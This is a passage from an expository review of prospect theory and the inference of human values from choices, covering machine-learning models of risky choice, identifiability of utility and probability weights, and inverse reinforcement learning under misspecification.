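Most of the experiments that shaped these theories used a few dozen questions, often chosen to reveal a particular effect. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, 2021). They paid each participant based on one randomly selected choice.

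*A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory*, a set of course slides, shows a typical problem from the data. Gamble A pays 26 with a probability of 95% and loses 1 otherwise. Gamble B pays 21 with a probability of 95% and 23 otherwise. A is worth 24.65 on average and B 21.10, but the participants chose B 63% of the time. Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameter estimates also predicts a preference for B, because it gives the 95% chance of winning 26 a weight of only 0.79.

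With this much data, Peterson and colleagues could let neural networks learn the shape of a theory's functions instead of guessing a formula for them. They built a series of networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last:

- **Expected utility:** the network learns a utility function, but has to multiply each utility by the stated probability, add up, and apply the logit rule.
- **Prospect theory:** it also learns a weighting function for the probabilities.
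- **Any value for each gamble:** it can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities however it likes, but has to value each gamble without looking at the other.
- **Context-dependent:** it takes in both gambles at once and can use any pattern at all to predict the choice.

Peterson and colleagues trained each network on up to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The expected-utility network correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.4% of problems, the prospect-theory network in 82.3% and the context-dependent network in 84.8%. These differences look small partly because the measure ignores how large each majority was. They relied mainly on squared error in the predicted choice rates. By that measure, moving from expected utility to prospect theory brought the smallest improvement, then allowing any value for each gamble brought a larger one, and letting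 the network compare the gambles brought the largest.

The ranking of the models depended on the amount of data. With as many problems as earlier experiments had used, cumulative prospect theory predicted choices better than the original version, and theories written by people predicted better than less constrained neural networks. With thousands of problems, both results reversed. The original version's lead over the cumulative one was slight, but it is some further evidence against rank dependence, from a task very different from Bernheim and Sprenger's. The learned weighting function still gave extra weight to low and medium probabilities, but much less than studies of prospect theory usually find. Peterson and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the wider range of problems.

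An unrestricted network predicts choices well, but it is hard to tell why. To find out what information it was using, Peterson and colleagues trained further networks that could use only some of the context. Predictions improved a little when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, and a lot when it could depend on the payoffs in the competing gamble. Letting the probabilities affect one another added little. People still seem to multiply something like a utility by something like a probability, but how they value a payoff depends on the other payoffs on offer.

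Peterson and colleagues then wrote a simpler model with this feature. It has two utility functions, one with loss aversion and one that treats gains and losses alike, and two weighting functions, one curved and one straight. The model blends these differently for each pair of gambles, based mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary. When one gamble is better than the other whatever happens, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. It predicted the majority choice in 84.2% of problems, nearly as often as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. This suggests that loss aversion and probability weighting are real patterns that appear in some choices but not others, which would help explain why estimates of λ vary so much between studies.

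### Adding theory to machine learning

Few analysts have 10,000 problems to learn from, and in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky and colleagues (2019) recommend starting from a good behavioural model when data are scarce. They used BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which combines a gamble's average payout with the results of four kinds of mental simulation, some of which compare the two gambles outcome by outcome. Their hybrid gives BEAST's prediction to a machine-learning program as one of its inputs, and the program learns when to adjust that prediction.

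Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST, two versions of cumulative prospect theory and two other models as behavioural inputs to the hybrid model, using 182 problems for training and 48 for testing. They report that the hybrid tended to predict better when the behavioural model predicted better on its own. With BEAST as its only behavioural input, the hybrid's predictions were about as accurate as the average choice of 17 randomly chosen participants (an "equivalent number of observations" of 16.75). Peterson and colleagues confirmed that BEAST outperformed every other model when data were limited, but their best networks overtook it as the data grew.

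Researchers have also used BEAST to produce training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes language models trained first on 20,000 artificial problems labelled with BEAST's predictions, and then on a much smaller set of human choices. BEAST's predictions give the models a rough picture of human choice, which the human data then correct.

Of the machine-learning models, Centaur relies least on any particular theory of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by further training an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human behaviour in many kinds of experiment, and its internal representations came to resemble human behavioural patterns more closely during training. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's creators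 propose it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they think such close imitation indicates some similarity in the underlying mechanisms.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes that step, arguing that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human had produced them. In Fudenberg and colleagues' terms, the criticism is that Centaur may be highly complete but is barely restrictive. This doesn't challenge Centaur's accuracy, so it matters much less to someone who only wants to forecast people's choices than to someone who wants to know why they made them.

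### From predictions to values

A network can predict choices without containing a utility function. Peterson and colleagues' context-dependent network takes in two gambles and returns the probability that people will choose the first. It doesn't assign a value to each gamble separately, and its predictions can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. An adviser therefore cannot read from it how much worse one outcome is than another.

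The expected-utility network contains a utility function because its designers gave it a layer that must act as one. That layer would exist even if people had no such function, and accurate predictions don't show that its values are correct. The blended model has two utility functions, and the choice between them depends on the gambles on offer. If one function gave a $100 loss a value of −100 and the other gave it −225, the model could predict a person's choices accurately, but an adviser would still have to decide how bad the loss is for that person.

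Varying the odds until the network predicts an even split, as an interviewer would with a patient, only replaces the patient's answers with good predictions of them. A network that predicted the patient with back pain perfectly would predict the same indifference at a 90% chance of full health, and the adviser would still need a theory of choice to turn that figure into a utility.

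## What choices can and cannot identify

Even with the right theory of choice, an adviser may be unable to turn the patient's answer into a utility, because several sets of parameters can fit the same answers. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A kind of data identifies a parameter if an unlimited amount of it would single out one value. Otherwise, more questions of the same kind reduce random error but can't settle which value is right.

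### Curvature and weighting

Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $30 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If their value function is v(x) = x^a and w(0.5) is the weight they give to a 50% chance, then 30^a = w(0.5) × 100^a, so w(0.5) = 0.3^a. Every positive a has a weight that fits this indifference, so the indifference alone can't identify either a or w(0.5).

| Exponent a | Weight of a 50% chance | What it would mean |
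|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | Extra money keeps its value, but the person heavily underweights the chance of winning |
| 0.88 | 0.35 | A little of the caution comes from curvature and most from weighting |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | The person follows expected utility |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | The person overweights the chance of winning, but extra money quickly loses its value |

Asking about other prizes and probabilities may not help. The two people agreed on every lottery offering a single prize or nothing, although only one of them had a curved utility function. If a chance p of winning x is worth w(p) × v(x), raising both functions to the same positive power leaves the order of all such options unchanged. The logit rule would distinguish between the two people, because it also uses the size of the difference in value between two options, but the result would depend on having the right model of error.

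Lotteries with two prizes above zero can separate curvature from weighting, but a single answer isn't enough. In a popular test by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choose in each of ten rows between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone with a linear value function and the 1992 weights would switch to the riskier lottery at 60%, one row later than someone who maximizes the average payout. An analyst who assumes expected utility would infer an exponent between 0.59 and 0.85, although the true exponent is 1.

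### A method in which the weights cancel

In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way to measure utility without knowing the weights. They called it the tradeoff method. In one of their experiments, participants imagined choosing between two investments whose returns depended on who won an election. The sums were in thousands of German marks or Dutch guilders:

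- **Common investment:** 80 if candidate 1 wins, 100 if candidate 2 wins.
- **New investment:** 10 if candidate 1 wins, Y if candidate 2 wins.

The participant's first answer, x₁, is the Y that makes the investments equally good. The experimenter then replaces the 100 with x₁ and asks again, which gives x₂, and so on.

Let π be the decision weight of a win by candidate 2. In rank-dependent utility, the weight of a win by candidate 1 is then 1 − π, and the two answers mean that

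- π × [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − π) × [u(80) − u(10)]
- π × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − π) × [u(80) − u(10)]

The right-hand sides are equal, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100). The weight π no longer appears, and the amounts 100, x₁ and x₂ are equally spaced in utility.

For example, two people might both have u(x) = √x. One gives a win by candidate 2 a weight of 0.5 and would answer 249 and then 465. The other gives it a weight of 0.4 and would answer 349 and then 748. Their answers differ, but the only power function that makes either set of three sums equally spaced has an exponent of 0.5. The analyst also doesn't need to know how likely each person thinks candidate 2 is to win, because π covers both the person's belief and any distortion of it. Wakker and Deneffe gave their participants no probabilities.

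They also applied the method to years of life. Participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. On a scale from 0 for 6 years to 1 for 31.5 years, the three answers in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Twenty participants also answered standard-gamble questions about their own three intermediate answers, which gave average utilities of 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88.

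In the investment experiment, the standard gambles gave 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79 for the corresponding sums of money. An analyst relying on them would conclude that extra years of life lose value much faster than extra money does. The tradeoff method showed similar curvature for both. Wakker and Deneffe infer that people are more cautious about years of life because they depart further from expected utility there, not because later years matter less to them.

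Once the utilities are known, the analyst can also measure the weights. If x₂ is halfway between x₀ and x₄ in utility, and the person finds x₂ as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of x₄ and a 30% chance of x₀, then w(0.7) = 0.5. Blavatskyy credits Abdellaoui, and Bleichrodt and Pinto, with building such procedures on the tradeoff method in 2000. But this step uses a sure outcome again, so loss aversion can affect the answer, as it does in the standard gamble.

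The tradeoff method is demanding because people have to compare two gambles at a time and give the uncertain event the same weight throughout. The outcomes must also keep their ranks, which is why the investment questions started at 100, above the 80 from the other candidate. Of the 54 participants in the life-years experiment, Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine for missing or inconsistent answers and another four because no number of years would have made up for the risk in the last question.

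Mistakes also carry over because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the person with a weight of 0.5 says 280 instead of 249 and then answers the second question correctly, the fitted exponent rises from 0.5 to about 0.7. With real payments, people could also gain by overstating an answer, since it becomes a prize in the next question.

The method works in both versions of prospect theory, so the dispute over whether rank matters doesn't affect it. Because the payoffs change from one question to the next, the method would fail if the value of a payoff depended on the other payoffs on offer, as Peterson and colleagues found in their 10,000 choice problems.

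### Reference points and beliefs

The reference point causes a similar problem. Suppose that a person gives a 50% chance its full weight of 0.5, and finds a sure $100 as good as a coin toss between $300 and nothing. At least three explanations fit:

- **The reference point is $0.** Both prizes are gains, and the value function has an exponent of 0.63.
- **The reference point is the sure $100.** The toss could win $200 or lose $100, the value function is linear, and λ is 2.
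- **The reference point is the $300 prize.** Every outcome but the prize is a loss, and the value function for losses has an exponent of 1.71, so each extra dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

All three also predict that the prize must be three times the sure amount, whatever that amount is, so changing the sums can't tell them apart. But they lead to different advice. An adviser who thinks the person is loss-averse, and treats loss aversion as a bias, would recommend the toss whenever the prize is above $200. An adviser who attributes the caution to the curvature of the value function would recommend it only above $300.

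A different kind of question can help tell the two people apart. If the lower prize in the toss is $50, a person with a reference point of $0 needs a top prize of about $162 to give up the sure $100, while the loss-averse person needs $200. But the analyst has to assume that the reference point doesn't change with the question, which is doubtful if it depends on what the person expects to get.

When people have not been told the odds, mistaken beliefs about them can look like probability weighting. Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari and colleagues faced this problem in a 2013 study of the deductibles (the part of a claim that a household pays itself) that American households chose for their car and home insurance. The households chose as if they substantially overweighted small probabilities of a claim. But the researchers could not tell whether households knew the odds and gave them too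 much weight, or believed that a claim was more likely than it was.

Suppose a household pays an extra $40 a year to lower its deductible by $500, and has a 4% chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saves it $20 a year on average. If the household values money linearly over such sums, it must be treating the 4% chance as at least 8%. The choice alone doesn't show whether the household overestimates the risk or understands it and overweights it. An insurer could test this by telling the household the true figure. The household should then switch to the cheaper policy only if it had overestimated the risk.

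### Learning the odds from experience

People often learn odds from experience rather than from a description, and this can reverse how they appear to weight rare outcomes. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave some participants written descriptions of lotteries. Others learned about the same lotteries by pressing buttons on a computer before making a choice for real money. Each press showed one sample outcome. People who read the descriptions chose as if they overweighted rare outcomes, as prospect theory predicts, while people who sampled chose as if they underweighted them.

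Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical participant drew about 15 outcomes, seven or eight from each option. Someone who draws seven times from a lottery with a 10% chance of a large prize has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. A person who never sees it seems to give it no weight if the analyst assumes they know the true odds, but they may not know that the prize exists.

In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience, and found that reliance on small samples was its largest cause. A gap remained even when samples closely matched the true odds, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

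The 1992 probability weights come from choices between gambles described in writing. An analyst who applies them to behaviour that people learned from experience, such as a commuter's choice of route, may correct in the wrong direction. A commuter who has never met the rare traffic jam on one road is ignoring it, but the analyst will assume that the commuter overweights it.

### Ordinary maximization near a disaster

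Some patterns from prospect theory can appear without any unusual preferences. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a simulated agent that maximizes its expected total reward, with each step's reward counting for 5% less than the one before. The agent's position is like a bank balance, where reaching zero means ruin, which brings a penalty and ends the process.

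In one example, where the penalty is 100, the agent can add 1 to its balance for certain, or take a gamble with a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the agent takes the sure gain when a loss would ruin it, because it would also lose all its future gains. In another example, where the penalty is 100,000, the agent must either lose 16 for certain or take a gamble that loses 18 on average. It gambles when it is close to ruin, because only a win can delay ruin. An observer who treated each choice as a separate lottery would conclude that the agent avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses.

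Chen also compared how much the agent's expected future reward falls after a loss with how much it rises after a win. Far from ruin, the ratio settles at about 2.23, close to the 1992 estimate of λ. The loss is larger than the win, but that doesn't fully explain the ratio, because Chen's formula still gives about 2.1 with equal sums and the same odds.

These numbers overstate the similarity to loss aversion. Far from ruin, the agent always takes the gamble because the gamble has the higher average payout, so the ratio has no visible effect on its choices there. A person with a linear value function and a λ of 2.25 would turn the gamble down at any distance from ruin. Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour, and the model leaves out probability weighting and framing. An analyst can often test for this kind of caution by checking whether it disappears when people have enough savings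 to absorb a loss.

### Separating values from biases

All these explanations assume something about how values lead to choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Prospect theory with fixed parameters is one such rule. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from that.

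Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour. Their proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. More data can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do.

A natural reply is that such a planner is contrived, and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, and consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

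- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person's only goal in each situation is to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standard.

Any explanation that fits must be enough to reconstruct the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations is that program plus a few extra lines, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. A believable explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it longer.

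Simplicity can't even determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation that fits, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. If a patient avoids risky operations, the explanation that she wants to die and always fails to act on it is almost as simple, by this measure, as the explanation that she wants to live.

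These results assume a programming language in which such small changes are short to write. They also don't rule out inferring preferences. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Prospect theory already contains one, that people prefer more money to less, which is enough to rule out the reversed explanation for choices about money.

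Prospect theory doesn't determine where the loss-aversion parameter λ belongs. An analyst can include it in the reward function, as part of how bad losses are for the person, or in the planner, as a bias that distorts the person's choices. Both versions predict the same behaviour, so no choice can settle the disagreement between an analyst who corrects for loss aversion and one who respects it.

### When the model is slightly wrong

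In practice, researchers assume a planner and infer only the reward function. In three mathematical papers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if people follow the logit rule, an observer who uses the wrong β will still rank all possible courses of action correctly, because the wrong β makes every inferred reward too large or too small by the same factor.

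Most other errors can seriously distort the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1. They prove that, for the logit rule and many others, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be almost 1, however closely the person's behaviour matches the assumed model.

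This can happen when people are nearly indifferent between two options. With β = 1, someone for whom option A is better than B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, while someone for whom B is better by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. A half-percentage-point change in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference. The reversal may matter little to a person who hardly cares which option they get, but the distance measure counts it as complete however weak the preferences are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

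A wrong discount rate can cause larger errors. Consider someone for whom a reward one step away counts for 0.90 of its value. They are indifferent to a loan that pays 900 now and costs 1,000 at the next step. If the lender adds a gift worth 1 to them, they take the loan. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 thinks the repayment costs them the equivalent of 910 now, and concludes that the gift must be worth more than 10. If the loan is ten times as large, the observer concludes that the same gift is worth more than 100.

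Adding such a loan to a reward function never changes the person's behaviour, so the observer can't tell whether the true reward function contains one or how large it is. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the discount rate, however small, there are some reward functions for which the observer's inference will be wrong by a distance of at least 0.5.

Errors about probabilities work the same way as the error in the loan example. A bet with a 1% chance of winning 99,000 and a 99% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected value of zero, so someone who maximizes expected reward is indifferent to it. An observer who thinks the chance of winning is 1.1% would calculate its expected value as 100. An observer who ignores a person's mistaken beliefs or probability weighting makes this kind of error, which is largest when rare outcomes have large consequences.

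These worst-case results allow for every possible reward function, including ones with enormous hidden loans and bets. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one is still allowed. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites simulations by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors but more accurate models reduced them. That is some reason to keep improving the model of choice, even if no model will ever be exactly right.

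### Learning someone's attitude to risk

An observer who already knows the rewards can try to learn the person's attitude to risk instead. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that a person making a series of choices maximizes the expected utility of the total reward, with a utility function the observer doesn't know. The best action can therefore depend on what the person has already collected. In their example, someone who already has €1,000 might try for €150 at the risk of getting nothing, while someone with no money takes a sure €50.

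A choice in one environment reveals little about U. Suppose that U(€0) = 0 and U(€100) = 1, and that someone takes a sure €50 over a coin toss that pays €100 or nothing. The observer learns only that U(€50) is at least 0.5. If the person also prefers the €50 to a 60% chance of €100, but not to a 70% chance, then U(€50) lies between 0.6 and 0.7. This is the standard gamble method, using choices observed in different environments instead of answers to questions.

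Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour in one environment but predict entirely different behaviour in another. An observer who saw a person's best actions under every possible combination of rewards and probabilities could identify that person's utility function exactly. Nobody can collect that much data, but each additional environment can rule out some candidate functions.

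All this depends on the person following expected utility. Someone with a linear value function and the 1992 weights would make the same three choices, because w(0.6) is 0.47 and w(0.7) is 0.53. They value €50 exactly half as much as €100, but the observer would put the ratio between 0.6 and 0.7. More environments of this kind would narrow the range around the wrong number. Environments with different prizes would eventually produce contradictions, as with the person whose fitted exponent ranged from 1.37 to 0.31, which would show the observer that the model was wrong.

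Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small environment with five steps. Ten chose different actions in the same situation depending on how much money they had already collected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't represent this behaviour. But the behaviour is only weak evidence for expected utility, because people whose reference point moved with their winnings might do the same.

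### When uncertainty helps

Uncertainty can also make inference easier. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × c from treating and q × (1 − c) from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

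Doctors' decisions reveal c only in doubtful cases. A doctor who treats patients at a 12% risk but not at 8% must have a c between 0.08 and 0.12. If tests always settled the question, every doctor would treat the same patients, whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions an observer needs to estimate c. Estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 74 decisions if patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about ten times as many if only a tenth as many patients have risks close to c.

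The observer can still work out c if the doctor isn't perfectly rational but makes the best use of limited information, such as only blood pressure and heart rate. Under further conditions, the observer can do this without knowing which information the doctor ignores, but needs to see more decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because Laidlaw and Russell assume in advance what kind of mistakes the doctor makes.

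They also assume that the doctor minimizes expected cost, and leave prospect theory to future work. Suppose the doctor thinks that missing a heart attack is 9 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so that c is 0.1, but weights probabilities according to the 1992 estimates for losses. This doctor would treat anyone with at least a 4% risk. An observer who assumed expected utility would conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 24 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. With data on more patients, the observer could estimate the 4% threshold more precisely, but would still not know how much of it came from the doctor's values and how much from the weighting.

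## Learning reward functions with prospect-theory models

A delivery robot might learn from its owner's choices between a short route with a 1% chance of bumping into someone and a slower, safe one. Suppose the owner considers a collision as bad as 100 seconds of delay. The owner has a linear value function but weights probabilities according to the 1992 estimates for losses, which give a 1% chance a weight of about 0.04. The owner will therefore accept a detour of up to 3.97 seconds to avoid the risk. A learning program that assumes expected utility divides 3.97 by 0.01 and infers that a collision is as bad as 397 seconds of delay, about four times the true figure.

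As long as the robot meets only 1% risks, its choices will match the owner's. But at a crowded doorway where the chance of a collision is 50%, the robot calculates an expected loss of 0.5 × 397, or about 198 seconds, and will take a detour of more than three minutes to avoid it. The owner would accept a detour of at most 45 seconds, or 50 if they used the true probability. The robot's detour is therefore far too long whether the owner's probability weighting is a bias or a preference.

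The size of the error depends on the risks in the choices that the program learned from.

| Chance of a collision in those choices | Longest detour the owner accepts | Inferred cost of a collision | Longest detour the robot takes at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 seconds | 397 seconds | 198 seconds |
| 10% | 17 seconds | 170 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 50% | 45 seconds | 91 seconds | 45 seconds |

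A program that allows for probability weighting can recover the true cost from choices at two different risks. The owner accepts 3.97 seconds at 1% and 45.4 seconds at 50%, so the weight of a 50% chance must be 11.4 times that of a 1% chance. The 1992 formula matches this ratio when δ = 0.69, which gives a cost of 100 seconds. Prelec's formula, fitted to the same two choices, gives 97. The choice of formula makes little difference here, but the program still has to assume the shape of the value function.

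### Learning from surprises

The robot's owner knows the odds, but people often learn the value of an action by trying it. Q-learning, a standard model of this process, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After each action, it calculates a surprise:

surprise = reward + discounted value of the best next action − old estimate

Standard Q-learning updates a value estimate by adding a fraction of the surprise (the temporal-difference error) to the old estimate. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) first put the surprise through a function shaped like prospect theory's value function, with separate exponents and multipliers for good and bad surprises.

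Suppose a button pays $100 or nothing with equal probability, and a learner counts bad surprises double. Both exponents are 1, and the learner adds a tenth of each adjusted surprise to its estimate of the button's value. If the current estimate is $50, a win raises it by $5 and a loss lowers it by $10, so the estimate tends to fall. It levels off at about $33, where a good surprise of $67 balances a bad surprise of $33 counted twice. Gul's theory of disappointment aversion gives the same value for this lottery when disappointing outcomes count double. In both models, the reference point is the value of the lottery.

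Transforming the surprises nonlinearly has an effect similar to probability weighting, though the method has no separate weighting function. If both exponents are 2 and the multipliers are equal, the learner values a 10% chance of $100 at $25 and a 90% chance at $75. This is the familiar pattern of overvaluing long shots and undervaluing near certainties. With exponents of 0.5, the pattern reverses, and the learner values the same lotteries at about $1 and $99.

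Shen and colleagues tested the model on 30 young adults who invested between 0 and 3 euros at a time in an imaginary stock market. Each person played 80 rounds of three decisions. Large investments led to better opportunities later in the round, so a consistently bold investor could expect a return of 90 per round and a consistently cautious one a loss of 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the best path, and six mostly followed the worst.

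Shen and colleagues scored each model on fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Their model beat ordinary Q-learning by 500 points, while an expected-utility version, which applied its curve to rewards instead of prediction errors, beat it by only 23. Both versions used the same family of curves, so the shape of the curve can't explain the difference. In the better model, rewards are measured from what the person had come to expect, rather than from zero as in the expected-utility version. This is fairly good evidence for a reference point that moves with experience.

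The study by Shen and colleagues is weaker evidence for the rest of prospect theory. Most participants had exponents below 1, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with earlier findings that people are cautious about gains and seek risk with losses. But in this model, exponents below 1 also tend to make rare outcomes count for less than their probability, whereas the 1992 weighting function makes them count for more. That fits the experiments in which people who learned the odds from experience seemed to underweight rare outcomes.

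### Inferring the curve from behaviour

Shen and colleagues' model predicts behaviour from a given set of parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, run it in reverse to estimate the parameters from observed behaviour. Their program works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the exponents and multipliers of the value function.
2. Calculate the value that an agent with those parameters would give to each action in each situation, by repeating the update until the values settle.
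3. Turn the values into choice probabilities with the logit rule, and calculate how probable they make the observed actions.
4. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the values, and so the probability of the observed actions.
5. Adjust the parameters in the direction that makes the observed actions more probable.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

The search can stop at a set of parameters that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so in their first tests Ratliff and Mazumdar ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result. They also shifted prospect theory's value function slightly, because with an exponent below 1 it becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes the calculations slow and unreliable. The shifted version has a finite slope there and almost the same shape everywhere else.

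The first test used simulated agents on a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching one square and a penalty of 1 for ending on another. An agent moved in its chosen direction 93% of the time and otherwise slipped in a random direction. The program learned from 1,000 journeys by each of several agents, some risk-seeking and others cautious and loss-averse to varying degrees. When it used the right kind of value function, it reproduced each agent's most likely path, and its choice probabilities were typically within a few percentage points of the agent's. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of journeys, so halving it took about four times as much data.

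Ratliff and Mazumdar also built a test from real prices and travel times for Uber rides in Washington. Simulated passengers decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. The learned choices were again close to the true ones, but the data contained no decisions by actual passengers.

These tests measure how well the program reproduces behaviour, which is easier than finding the right parameters. When Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted an exponential value function to an agent that followed prospect theory, the average error was more than three times as large, yet the program found the agent's most likely path. Checking only the path would not have revealed that the model was wrong. The program was also given all the rewards in advance, so it learned how an agent responded to gains and losses but did not have to infer what the agent wanted.

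Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues estimated attitudes to risk and rewards together in 2017, using coherent risk measures instead of prospect theory. A person who follows such a measure behaves as if they considered a range of possible probabilities and planned for the least favourable. One such measure is the average of an option's worst 25% of cases. Under this measure, a 1% chance of a collision has a weight of 4%, almost exactly the weight that the robot's owner gives it. But at a 50% chance, collisions make up all of the worst 25% of cases, so the weight rises to 100% and the person would accept a detour of 100 seconds, while the owner would accept only 45. Coherent risk measures can describe many kinds of caution, but they can't describe someone who is cautious about accidents and also buys lottery tickets.

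Ratliff and Mazumdar object that Majumdar and colleagues' approach doesn't distinguish the reward from the way a person makes decisions. Ratliff and Mazumdar's own method avoids this problem only because it takes the rewards as given.

### Pursuing a prospect-theory objective

Other programs start from a person's value and weighting functions and search for the behaviour that scores best by them. Prashanth L. A. and colleagues published such an algorithm in 2016, and Lepel and Barakat developed another in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Lepel and Barakat assume that surveys, experts or earlier experiments have supplied the two functions, and leave inferring people's preferences to future work.

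Even after a program has learned that the robot's owner considers a collision as bad as 100 seconds of delay, someone must decide whether the robot should plan with the true probabilities or the owner's decision weights. For a 1% risk of collision, the true probability justifies a detour of up to 1 second, while the owner's decision weight justifies up to 4 seconds. An engineer needs an algorithm like Lepel and Barakat's only if they regard the weighting as one of the owner's preferences.

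Cumulative prospect theory makes planning harder. A program that maximizes expected total reward can work backwards from the last decision, because the best final step doesn't depend on what might have happened elsewhere. Probability weighting rules this out, since the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among all the outcomes the plan could produce. Lepel and Barakat prove that the best plan may need to depend on earlier events, and may also need to include random choices.

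Two lotteries can illustrate the surprising need for random choices. With a linear value function and the 1992 weights for gains, a 1% chance of $100 is worth $5.53 and a 10% chance of $30 is worth $5.59. If a machine tosses a coin to decide between them, the person faces a 0.5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $30, which together are worth about $6.75, more than either lottery alone. Rare prizes get extra weight, so spreading the chance of winning over two of them increases the total. A person who regards their probability weighting as a mistake would be unlikely to want a machine to exploit it like this.

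Lepel and Barakat's algorithm runs its current plan many times and scores each run by its total reward and by how that total ranks among the others. It then adjusts the plan to make the high-scoring runs more likely. If the value and weighting functions are straight lines, the score is the total reward and the algorithm becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning method. The algorithm converges to a plan that no small adjustment would improve, but a very different plan might still be better.

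### Robots that anticipate cautious people

A robot that works alongside people may only need to predict what they will do. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested whether cumulative prospect theory helps with this. They compared it with a model in which people choose by expected reward plus logit noise. They gave both models the rewards and, in most cases, the probabilities.

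In the first study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow traffic light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions stated the chance directly, some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and others gave no figure. Participants had either 8 seconds or unlimited time to decide.

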